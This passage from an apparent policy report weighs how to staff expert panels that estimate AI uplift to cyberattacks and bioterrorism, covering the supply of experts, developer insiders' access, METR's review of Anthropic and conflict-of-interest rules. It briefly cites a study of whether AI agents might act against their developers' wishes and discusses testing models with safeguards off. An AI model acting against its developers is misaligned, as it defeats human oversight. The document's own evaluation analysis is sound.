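The number of experts depends heavily on how "expert" is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, the kind of multi-round survey from which the IDEA protocol derives, with 272 participants. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI research lab or a policy think tank, or three substantive research contributions. Participants decided themselves which of 24 risk areas they knew about. An organiser using rules like these can recruit a panel 30 times the size of SaferAI's, but many of the people recruited could not estimate how much an AI system helps an intruder gain administrator rights.

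The firmest figure for how many people know both AI and offensive security is a minimum of 20. SaferAI listed that many people for its pilot whom it considered expert in both AI and cybersecurity.

Workforce surveys cover far more people, but their questions are much looser. In July and August 2025, ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces (*Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, 2025). Of the respondents, 17% already had an AI qualification, 53% planned to get one, and 48% were working on their general knowledge of AI. AI was also the skill respondents most often said their teams needed (41%).

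The 17% is about 2,700 respondents, but an AI qualification need not involve much technical knowledge, and many of these people defend networks rather than attack them. If one in 20 of them works in offensive security and one in ten of those could pass the screening form, about 14 respondents would qualify. If the shares are one in ten and one in three, 90 would qualify. Both pairs of shares are guesses, and nothing in the survey favors either pair. The respondents are only a sample of the profession, so the full pool could be much larger than either figure.

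Employers want more people with AI skills. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, produced with a group of technology and recruitment firms in August 2026, covers job advertisements in the G7 countries. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 28.5% of cybersecurity advertisements required AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Skills that often appear in them include Python programming and prompt writing, but someone could have both without being able to judge what a benchmark score implies.

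Most of the advertised jobs are also in defensive security. The eight most common roles make up 80% of the advertisements, and none of them is penetration tester, the usual title for someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. Advertisements are evidence of what employers want, not of how many people can do the job.

Some evidence suggests that employers struggle to find either kind of expertise. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) cites a Cisco survey in which 49% of security leaders named hands-on experience with AI agents among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates, and 48% named technical depth in cybersecurity. These figures may not apply to the experienced people a panel needs. In a survey of about 1,000 people reported in SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of organisations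 thought their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells security training and ISC2 sells qualifications, so both have a commercial reason to emphasise such gaps.

None of these surveys counts people who know both machine learning and offensive security. In biology, it is hard to say who should be counted. When a reader asked how the tournament's experts compared with others in the field, Williams and the institute replied that it was unclear what a full list of biological-risk experts would look like. Without that list, nobody can work out what share of those experts know machine learning.

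### Competition from government evaluators

Government bodies that test AI models recruit from the same groups. The AI Security Institute has advertised two separate posts in London, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* and *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, both closing on 6 September 2026. The same team's open call, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, lists machine learning, the life sciences and chemistry as possible backgrounds. The institute says the team includes machine learning researchers, virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts.

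The institute therefore seems to look for both kinds of knowledge in the team rather than in each person. This would make sense if two-field experts were rare, but also if they were common, because specialists who work together every day can teach each other what they need to know. Panel members who meet for one workshop have much less opportunity to do so.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with industry for testing advanced AI, has looked for someone who knows both machine learning and biology. Its notice for an evaluator of biological AI models mentions a "severe shortage of candidates", but the phrase refers to the legal authority under which the agency hires, not to how many people know both fields. CAISI used the same phrase in a notice for a computer scientist who would draft technical guidelines, a job that involves no biology.

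For the higher grade of the biological post, CAISI wanted a leader in biological AI research, such as someone with highly cited publications or an influential benchmark. Few people can meet that standard, and a panel does not need members who do. For a separate post testing the chemical and biological abilities of language models, CAISI asked for expertise in the biological sciences. A biologist who spends a year or two in that job would probably become expert in both fields, so evaluators add to the supply of such experts as well as drawing on it.

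Pay limits how many such people the US government can attract. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the federal pay scale tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even median AI specialists. The institute campaigns for policy changes, and its comparison covers AI staff in general rather than people who also know biology. CAISI also invites outside experts to work with it as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations, which could take up spare hours they might otherwise give to a panel.

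### Whether the shortage will ease

Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread. ISC2's figures support this for security, where 70% of respondents had an AI qualification or planned to get one. By mid-2025, 28% of ISC2's respondents were using AI security tools at work and another 19% were testing them. Most of the ransomware nodes that need both fields require only interactional expertise in AI, which an experienced network tester could learn on the job.

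Forty-eight percent of the respondents felt exhausted from trying to keep up with the latest threats and technologies.

The supply of people with ten years of experience could also tighten in the 2030s if firms hire few beginners now. Coker notes that advertisements for senior cybersecurity posts grew by 65% between October 2025 and March 2026, while those for junior posts grew by only 5.9%. The prediction of a later shortage is a guess from six months of data.

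Demand for these experts is also growing. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice calls on developers to estimate and model systemic risks. The code also requires independent evaluators. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish the results. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were already worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation had too few resources to keep up with new risks. IFP, a think tank, expects AI to become more capable in biology and other fields, and argues that the US government needs more capacity to prepare for this.

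The number of people qualified for cybersecurity panels will probably rise over the next few years, because security professionals now learn much of what they need to know about AI on the job. Whether more of them will accept invitations is less certain, since employers and evaluators can offer a salary and a panel usually offers a small fee. The outlook in biology is harder to judge. A virologist who uses an AI assistant every day may learn what it gets wrong, but a machine learning researcher cannot pick up laboratory skills through everyday work.

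The spread of AI may also make it harder to find experts with experience of attacks made without useful help from AI, which they need to judge uplift. Jackson and colleagues expect data on such attacks to become harder to obtain as attackers adopt AI in ways that are difficult to see. Personal experience will probably become rarer too. A network tester who starts work in 2027 may never do the job without an AI system, and would know about unaided attacks only from older colleagues and old reports.

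## How many of them work for AI developers

Nobody appears to have counted how many experts in machine learning and either biology or offensive security work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of those who can be traced through published panels and benchmarks work elsewhere. Developers are the richest competitors for a panel's candidates, and if most of these experts worked for them, an organiser would have to choose between a panel with a stake in the answer and one short of essential knowledge. Developers do hold nearly all the information about their own systems.

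### Four positions

An expert's employer affects both what the expert can see and what the expert stands to gain. The table covers only what the expert can see.

| Position | Example | What the person can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a frontier AI developer | A biologist who tests a company's models | Unreleased models and internal results, as far as the job requires |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | A security firm that tests a model before release | Whatever the developer agrees to share |
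| Builder of biological AI tools | A protein designer at a biotechnology company | Their own tools, and other people's public models |
| Public or academic researcher | A university computer scientist | Public models and published results |

Some people fit more than one row. Staff of government evaluators draw a public salary but may see a model before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the institutes now called CAISI and the AI Security Institute, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, so civil servants on the project knew things about the model that university researchers could not. The institutes ran separate tests, which together covered biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

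Access to a developer's private information, on terms the developer has agreed to, identifies an outside evaluator better than payment does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money for examining Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

### Who sat on SaferAI's pilot panel

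Murray and colleagues published the names and employers of the nine people who attended the malware pilot, so it is possible to count how many worked for AI developers. The table uses the employer listed beside each name and ignores earlier jobs.

| Employer | People | Position |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2 | Public researcher, at a body that tests developers' models |
| Inria, France's national computer science institute | 2 | Public researcher |
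| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 1 | Public employee |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank | 1 | Counted here with public researchers |
| Pattern Labs, a firm that tests AI models for security risks | 1 | Outside evaluator |
| Cisco Systems | 2 | None of the four |

Cisco sells networking and security products and does not train frontier models, so its two employees fall outside the scheme. Nobody on the list worked for a frontier AI developer. SaferAI chose these people for their knowledge of both AI and cybersecurity, so it is possible, at least in security, to form a panel of experts in both fields without using developers' employees. The panel had only nine members, though, and only five gave complete, usable answers. The published estimates are anonymous, so readers can't tell where those five worked.

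If SaferAI had drawn its nine people at random from all two-field experts, the absence of developer employees among them would mean that probably fewer than 28% of such experts work for developers. At a share of 28%, the chance of drawing none would have been about 5%. At 50%, it would have been 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500.

But Murray and colleagues did not choose their invitees at random. They invited 20 people from think tanks, academia, "research labs" and government, and "research labs" could include the developers' own. They did not publish the employers of the nine people who declined or of the two who accepted but could not attend. In principle, all nine who declined could have worked for developers, perhaps declining because their employers objected, and developer staff would then have been almost half of the invitees. The team might equally have left developer staff off the list on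 purpose. So although the pilot is good evidence that qualified people exist outside the developers, it is very weak evidence of what share of the field they make up.

In future, organisers could easily publish the job positions, without names, of everyone they invite and of those who accept. If developer staff made up a much smaller share of those who accept than of those invited, that would suggest they refuse more often than others.

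### Biology

The closest case in biology is less informative. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to supply their own estimates for his model of epidemics caused by a lone attacker. Their median estimates were close to his. In his summary, he describes the experts as biosecurity specialists but doesn't give their names or employers. He also thanks 33 people for discussions and interviews and names two peer reviewers, again without giving employers.

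So it is unclear whether any of the six worked for a developer, or whether any knew machine learning. The case shows that a biological panel of this size is feasible, but we can't count it as a second example of a panel without insiders.

Another way to find people who have both kinds of knowledge is to look at who writes benchmark questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* identifies the three publicly described biology benchmarks that developers use most. Outside organisations made two of them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about fixing problems in complex laboratory work. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for science, made the Language Agent Biology Benchmark.

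The virology test's questions often depend on practical skill that virologists seldom write down, and its makers tried to ensure that nobody could find the answers on the internet. Virologists who could search the web averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. To write such a test, a team needs to know what goes wrong in the lab and what a language model could look up. SecureBio could have paired virologists with AI researchers, so perhaps no one person knew both, but the team worked outside the companies that use the test.

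SecureBio has since moved closer to AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as one of its outside evaluators, along with the consulting firm Accenture. Someone at SecureBio might therefore count as an independent benchmark author one year and a developer's evaluator the next, so an organiser should ask about current projects as well as the employer.

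### Reasons to expect more of them inside

AI developers clearly need such people. Righetti notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all test whether their models help people with virology tasks more than existing tools such as the internet do. Designing these tests and interpreting the results takes knowledge of both biology and AI. But a company can hire contractors, get help from a government institute or split the work between two employees with different expertise, so the tests are weak evidence of how many two-field experts it employs.

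Pay also draws people to industry. The America First Policy Institute's comparison with federal salaries covers AI specialists in general, so it doesn't show what developers pay people who also know biology or offensive security. Employees may also receive company shares, which salary figures don't include.

These are sensible reasons to expect some concentration of experts at AI developers, and that concentration is probably increasing as the companies grow. But these reasons don't show that a panel has to include insiders to be competent.

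### What insiders can see

Employees of a developer have access to at least three kinds of evidence that other experts mostly lack.

Some of it concerns the company's unreleased models. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered one called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The test doesn't involve malware or viruses, but the scores show how far an outsider can underestimate what a company already has. The company's report also described the situation on 15 July, so even a careful reader was about a month behind.

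Insiders may also know what a model can do without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. Someone who tests only the public version may measure how often the model refuses instead of what it can do. Since SaferAI's questions assume that the safeguards have failed, its experts need to know how the model performs without them.

A company that runs a model for its customers can also look for people who try to use it for crime. SaferAI's experts disagreed about whether criminal groups would use the time AI saves them to make more attacks, and the cases a company finds are direct evidence on that question. Outsiders learn of these cases only when the company publishes them or when investigators find traces of AI in an attack. Even the company has a partial view, because it can't watch people who run downloadable models on their own machines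 and may never learn whether an attack succeeded.

SaferAI's experts can answer questions about a hypothetical system without knowing whether any company has built one. Inside information matters more when the modellers place a real system on the curve, or when a question is about the present, such as how many groups already use AI. An organiser who asks only about hypothetical systems therefore loses less by leaving insiders out.

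### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of the size of the gap, but only by analogy. It concerned how much AI speeds up AI research and did not measure the gap in biology or security.

Outside evaluators ordinarily work from limited material. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It could also test the model over ten business days, with its reasoning visible. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed it off.

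The assessment METR published in November went much deeper. *Bot Mutiny* puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks, with about 15 staff interviews. In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could study data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model.

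METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can follow the part of the argument that uses an index combining many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4.

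METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and describe, in general terms, the important evidence it had to leave out.

People disagree about how much the hidden evidence should matter to an outsider. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result. Employees had been warning publicly for some time that progress was fast, and he thought others should have believed them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that recent internal models raised the benchmark estimate only from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But he reports that METR's team, specialists who had followed the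 subject closely from outside, had not expected a substantial acceleration. They seem to have changed their minds once they saw the internal data. Their reaction is a better guide than his to what a typical panel member would miss, because most experts would not take a company's staff at their word.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and even with access to it, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure how to put it together. METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the August report, METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

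How much an evaluator can publish depends on the subject. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026 for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from a few flagged passages, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

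Biology and offensive security are likely to be among the harder subjects to share safety information about. Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it is commercially sensitive, and some because it could help malicious actors. Commercial secrets usually lose their value as competitors catch up, but a detailed account of where an AI system helped a beginner through difficult virology could stay dangerous for years.

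A panel's discussion round depends on shared evidence, but a member who has seen a developer's confidential results may have to say "I think the figure is higher" without explaining why. The other members must then either defer to that person or ignore them, because they can't assess the evidence themselves. A well-informed insider may therefore improve a panel's estimates by less than their knowledge would suggest. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking the developer, before the workshop, which results its employee may describe.

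### Bengio's call to leave

AI developers could have fewer experts in both fields if employees act on a public appeal from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. On 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He did not think any company, or either the United States or China, was prepared to build AI safely.

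Bengio acknowledged the main argument for staying, which is that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that groups like his need people like them, and he could offer some of them an alternative because Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

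Several statements from the month before address the same issue, though none was a reply to Bengio's letter. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important members of staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Some people therefore share Bengio's fears and still choose to stay. The disagreement is about whether an employee can do more good with inside access than by withdrawing their labour, and no evidence yet settles it.

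Another route is to leave a developer, as Joe Benton did when he moved from Anthropic to METR about six weeks before Bengio's letter. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he left because he believed that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. His post is about AI safety in general, and nothing in it suggests that he works on biology or offensive security, but an expert in machine learning and one of those fields could make the same move.

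Former employees would be useful panel members. They have lasting knowledge of how a developer tests its models and which published results deserve suspicion, but their knowledge of particular systems goes out of date. Cybench went from mostly unsolved to almost fully solved in about two years, so someone who left a developer a year ago may have a badly outdated picture of what its models can do. People who move to an evaluator with continuing access, as Benton planned to, can keep their knowledge current, but the developer will again limit what they can disclose.

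## Conflicts of interest and how to handle them

An expert has a conflict of interest when they could gain or lose from the answer they give. The conflict exists whether or not it changes the answer, so an organiser can use a form to record conflicts but not to measure bias. Many people who know both machine learning and either biology or offensive security have a conflict, because the companies, evaluators and funders who pay for this knowledge often care what the estimates are.

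### Which way each interest could push

| Interest | How it could lower an estimate of uplift | How it could raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or shares from an AI developer | A low figure makes a release easier to defend | A high figure makes the product look powerful |
| Contract to evaluate a developer's models | The developer may prefer to rehire an evaluator who finds little | Serious risks create demand for more evaluations |
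| Confidentiality agreement | The expert can't cite secret evidence for a high figure, so gives a more ordinary one | The expert can't cite secret failures that would justify a low figure |
| Grant from a funder worried about AI risk | The expert may play down the risk to look independent | The funder may prefer work that finds large risks |
| A tool that regulation would restrict | A low figure helps to keep the tool freely available | A high figure for someone else's tool draws attention away |
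| A public position already taken | The expert defends an earlier claim that the fears are exaggerated | The expert defends an earlier warning |

The entries come from reasoning about who stands to gain, not from measurements on AI panels.

An employee whose company is about to release a model may have conflicting incentives when estimating its risks. If the company has promised to hold back any model that helps attackers too much, a low estimate helps it release on time. But if the company also sells an AI system that finds security flaws for customers, a high estimate of what the system can do for an attacker advertises what it can do for a defender. The organiser can't tell from the employer's name alone which incentive is stronger, so it helps to ask what decision the estimate will inform.

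Owning shares adds to an employee's conflict of interest but doesn't make it any clearer which way their answers will be biased. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and employees who own shares in a company have a direct interest in what investors think of it. Investors may like a powerful product but dislike the regulation that a dangerous one attracts. One answer on a panel of nine is unlikely to move a share price, so loyalty to colleagues and long exposure to the company's way of thinking probably influence employees more than their shares do. A share offering may also make recruitment harder, because US securities law restricts what a company can say in public around an offering, and its lawyers may not want staff to publish estimates of what its models can do.

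An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR took no payment for examining Anthropic's internal data, but an organisation that studies unreleased models can't do that work if developers stop granting access.

A conflict of interest can also come from an expert's employer. A researcher with no personal ties may work for a think tank that depends on grants from a funder with strong views. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes advice on new drugs from committees of outside experts, has a similar problem. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has policies on the conflicts of its scientific members but has given less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations receive money from drug companies. A declaration form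 for an AI panel should therefore ask who funds the expert's employer. The organisers should fill it in too, because a group that is paid to model AI risk gets more work when the risk looks large.

Experts can also have a conflict of interest over money or jobs they hope to get later. The journal Science investigated doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014, and found that drug companies had often paid them or supported their research afterwards. The agency's safeguards do not cover these later ties. An academic on an AI panel might similarly hope to join a developer, so the form should also cover job applications and hiring discussions in progress.

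An expert can also reduce the estimated uplift by raising the baseline, even without giving a low estimate for the AI system. An estimate of 40% with AI gives an uplift of 15 percentage points over a baseline of 25%, but only 5 points over a baseline of 35%. SaferAI sets the baselines itself, which prevents panel members with a conflict of interest from setting them but gives its own staff a large influence on the result.

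### Employers and risk judgments in other fields

Researchers have compared risk judgments by employer, both among toxicologists and among scientists and engineers asked about nuclear waste. Others have compared the votes of drug advisers with and without financial ties to the companies concerned. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarise a survey they published in 1992, when Neil's surname was Kraus. They questioned 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

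The difference was large for one statement: if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put it to all 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society in 1993 and received 150 replies (*Intuitive Toxicology II*). They sent a similar survey to 857 British toxicologists and received 312 replies (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The table gives the share of each group that agreed.

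| Survey | Replies | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 1992 | 170 | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, 1993 | 150 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain, 1994 | 312 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists agreed least in all three countries, but the gap between them and the academics was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that neither the Canadian nor the British gap is statistically significant by itself.

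The Canadian and British toxicologists also responded to a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Britain, 51.7% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 36.9% of academics. When the statement specified that the study had found cancer, agreement fell by 22 points in industry and rose slightly among academics. In Canada, it fell by 26 points in industry and 13 among academics. Industry toxicologists therefore trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, or more, until the tests linked a chemical to cancer.

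Bias may explain this, but so may other differences between the groups. Industry toxicologists may have seen more false alarms, and 85.5% of all British respondents thought that animal studies overestimate cancer risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Slovic and colleagues also warn that employer was correlated with many other factors. Academics did more research and had less experience of risk assessment. Women rated most hazards as riskier than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the British academics but 22.9% of the British industry toxicologists.

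An AI panel would have the same difficulty, because developers' employees are likely to know more about models and less about attackers than the other members. The surveys also asked people whether they agreed with general statements rather than asking them for probabilities. They are a good reason to expect answers on an AI panel to differ by employer, but a poor guide to how large the differences would be.

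In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) used a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers to separate the effects of employer and field on perceived risk. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk than business consultants and the staff of federal organisations and private research laboratories.

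The data seem to come from a survey described in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991). It covered members of a scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. Sandia National Laboratories, which is part of the federal nuclear programme, paid for the survey. People may have chosen employers that suited their views, since someone who already thinks nuclear waste is manageable is more likely to take a job managing it. A survey taken at one time can't separate that choice from the influence of the job.

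The finding about federal staff suggests that a public salary doesn't make someone neutral. The US government had its own stake, since it had produced nuclear waste and had to put it somewhere. Many governments now promote their AI industries while also testing the models, so a civil servant on an AI panel may also have an employer with a stake in the answer.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analyses 15,739 votes on new drugs by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those whose only financial interest was in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who served on advisory boards solely for that company had 4.97 times the odds. Members with interests in both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from those with no ties.

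Suppose, for illustration, that a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting for the company. A member with a financial interest only in that company would then have about a 69% chance, and one on its advisory board about 88%. If AI is similar, an organiser should worry more about a developer's regular adviser than about someone who owns a few of its shares.

Working for several companies is probably a weaker safeguard against bias for an AI evaluator than for a drug evaluator. Approval of one company's drug can hurt its competitors, so ties to the company and its competitors may cancel out. A low estimate of uplift, however, helps every AI developer that wants lighter regulation.

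Other studies of the drug committees disagree about how much conflicts matter. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that members' interests affected their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that, under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were significantly less likely to.

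These votes were all about a named company's product, but most of SaferAI's questions are about a hypothetical system, so the evidence applies best when someone has to place a real company's model on the curve.

### Rules already in force

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the European AI Office on the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can't work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term. They also can't have a contract with a provider that could affect their independence. They must declare their own relevant interests and those of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The Commission considers conflicts again when it assigns each task. The Act also forbids members to take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's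 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers. People with strong public views can therefore serve. The Commission lists 60 members, most of them academics, including Yoshua Bengio, who in October urged safety-minded staff to leave frontier developers. Readers know his views and can allow for them, and a ban on strong opinions would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about the subject.

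The EU rule could exclude a large share of a small panel of experts in both fields. If SaferAI had applied the rule to the malware pilot, the pilot might have lost three of its nine participants: the person from Pattern Labs, if that firm had contracts with developers, and the two Cisco employees, if any Cisco product counts as an AI system.

The EU's code of practice for developers also uses the word "independent", but applies it to external evaluators, who are appointed by the companies whose models they evaluate. An evaluator could therefore satisfy the code while holding a contract that would keep them off the scientific panel. The difference makes some sense, because an expert needs some agreement with the developer to test an unreleased model but not to judge the published results.

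The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which assesses whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer, is stricter. Its *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) reaffirms that every member of the working groups that write and decide on IARC's assessments must be free of conflicts. IARC posts the names of potential members about two months before a meeting so that outsiders can report undisclosed interests. The report also recommends that members give up paid work related to the topic, such as appearing as an expert witness, until IARC publishes the assessment.

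An organiser of an AI panel could easily copy the early posting of names. The ban on paid work would be harder, because few professional evaluators could afford to turn down contracts for months in return for a panel's small fee.

IARC has a separate role, the invited specialist, for people whose knowledge it needs but whose interests bar them from membership. IARC (2019) does not let them chair the meeting or draft text that describes or interprets cancer data. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, complains that IARC reduces experts from outside academia and research institutes to observers. The council has an obvious interest in this, but it is right that a rule based on employers can exclude knowledgeable people.

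Rules in the United States allow more exceptions. Federal law requires the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to keep people with relevant conflicts off their committees unless the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclosed. The law separately requires a fair balance of members, so people with opposing public positions can serve together.

The FDA may also grant a waiver when the need for an advisory committee member's expertise outweighs the conflict, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) describes a limited waiver that let members join the discussion but not vote.

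In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit membership on its advisory committees for employees of the companies it regulates, though they could still attend meetings. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* points out that company representatives already served only as non-voting members. The FDA, like IARC, therefore already heard from company experts without letting them decide the result.

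### Five ways to handle a conflict

Disclosure is the easiest option, and it excludes only experts who refuse to declare their interests. But readers must then decide how to use the information. If an expert with shares in an AI developer estimates a risk at 20%, readers can't tell whether to adjust that figure up or down, or by how much.

Disclosure would be more useful if readers could see how experts' interests relate to their answers. An organiser could label each anonymous estimate with the expert's broad group, such as developer staff, outside evaluators or independent experts. Each group would need at least three people, or the label might reveal who gave the estimate.

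Excluding an expert who has a conflict of interest also removes that expert's knowledge. In a study for the FDA, Ackerley and colleagues tried to measure this loss using 124 committee members from 16 meetings. They scored each member on an index that combined publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers for financial conflicts averaged 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the others. The researchers then looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 candidates with similar scores, but many would also have needed waivers, and the researchers did not ask whether the candidates were willing to serve.

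The index measures eminence more than accuracy, and Burgman and colleagues found little connection between the two in their workshops. Excluding the most eminent people may therefore harm the estimates less than you would expect from the scores. It may also have unintended effects. Cooper and Golec found that after Congress passed a law that in effect excluded members with conflicts, average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval rose. If the conflicts had mainly pushed members towards approval, those votes should have fallen.

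Excluding experts with conflicts of interest could weaken an AI panel more than a drug committee, because few people may be expert in both fields. A drug company also has to give the FDA its trial results to get approval, so the evidence remains available when an expert is excluded. AI developers have no such duty to a private panel. The EU's panel is better placed to get evidence, because a member working on a task can, if a third of the panel agrees, ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer.

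A milder option is to exclude people only from certain nodes. A developer's employee has more to gain from a judgement about their own company's model than from one about a hypothetical system. The organiser could let them estimate how much a hypothetical system at each capability level would help an intruder spread through a network, then ask someone else to judge which level the company's model has reached. However, this excludes the employee from the question where their inside knowledge is most useful. The separation is also less clear at the highest levels, where an insider may recognise the "hypothetical" system as their employer's latest model.

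Excluding an expert from some nodes in the main set would also force the modellers to fill the gaps with another expert's answers. This weakens the correlations between nodes, just as dividing the nodes among experts does.

Capping the share of insiders on a panel limits their influence while keeping some of their judgment. Since the simulation picks an expert at random for each run, three insiders on a panel of eight would supply the values in 37.5% of runs. With a cap of one in five, they would supply at most 20%. The exact limit is arbitrary, and a cap does little to limit insiders' influence in the discussion round, where one well-informed person can sway everyone else. If the cap leaves only one insider, the panel also has inside knowledge of only one company.

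The remaining option is to invite insiders to supply facts but not estimates, which keeps most of their knowledge and loses only their judgment about what the facts imply. They can still influence the result by choosing which facts to supply. Gentilini and colleagues found that among members of the public who spoke at FDA meetings, the odds of giving favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for those with financial ties. People who volunteer to speak may be more partisan than an expert who answers an organiser's questions, but the association between financial ties and favourable positions was more consistent among these speakers than among the members who voted.

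The organiser can reduce this risk by sending the same written questions to every developer. Good questions leave little room for selective answers. One example is how often the model completes an eight-hour attack on a test network with its safeguards off, and in how many attempts. The organiser should also ask which relevant results the company is withholding. An independent AI evaluator can then check the answers before the panel sees them. The EU's panel can do something similar publicly by holding hearings with outside parties and publishing the conclusions.

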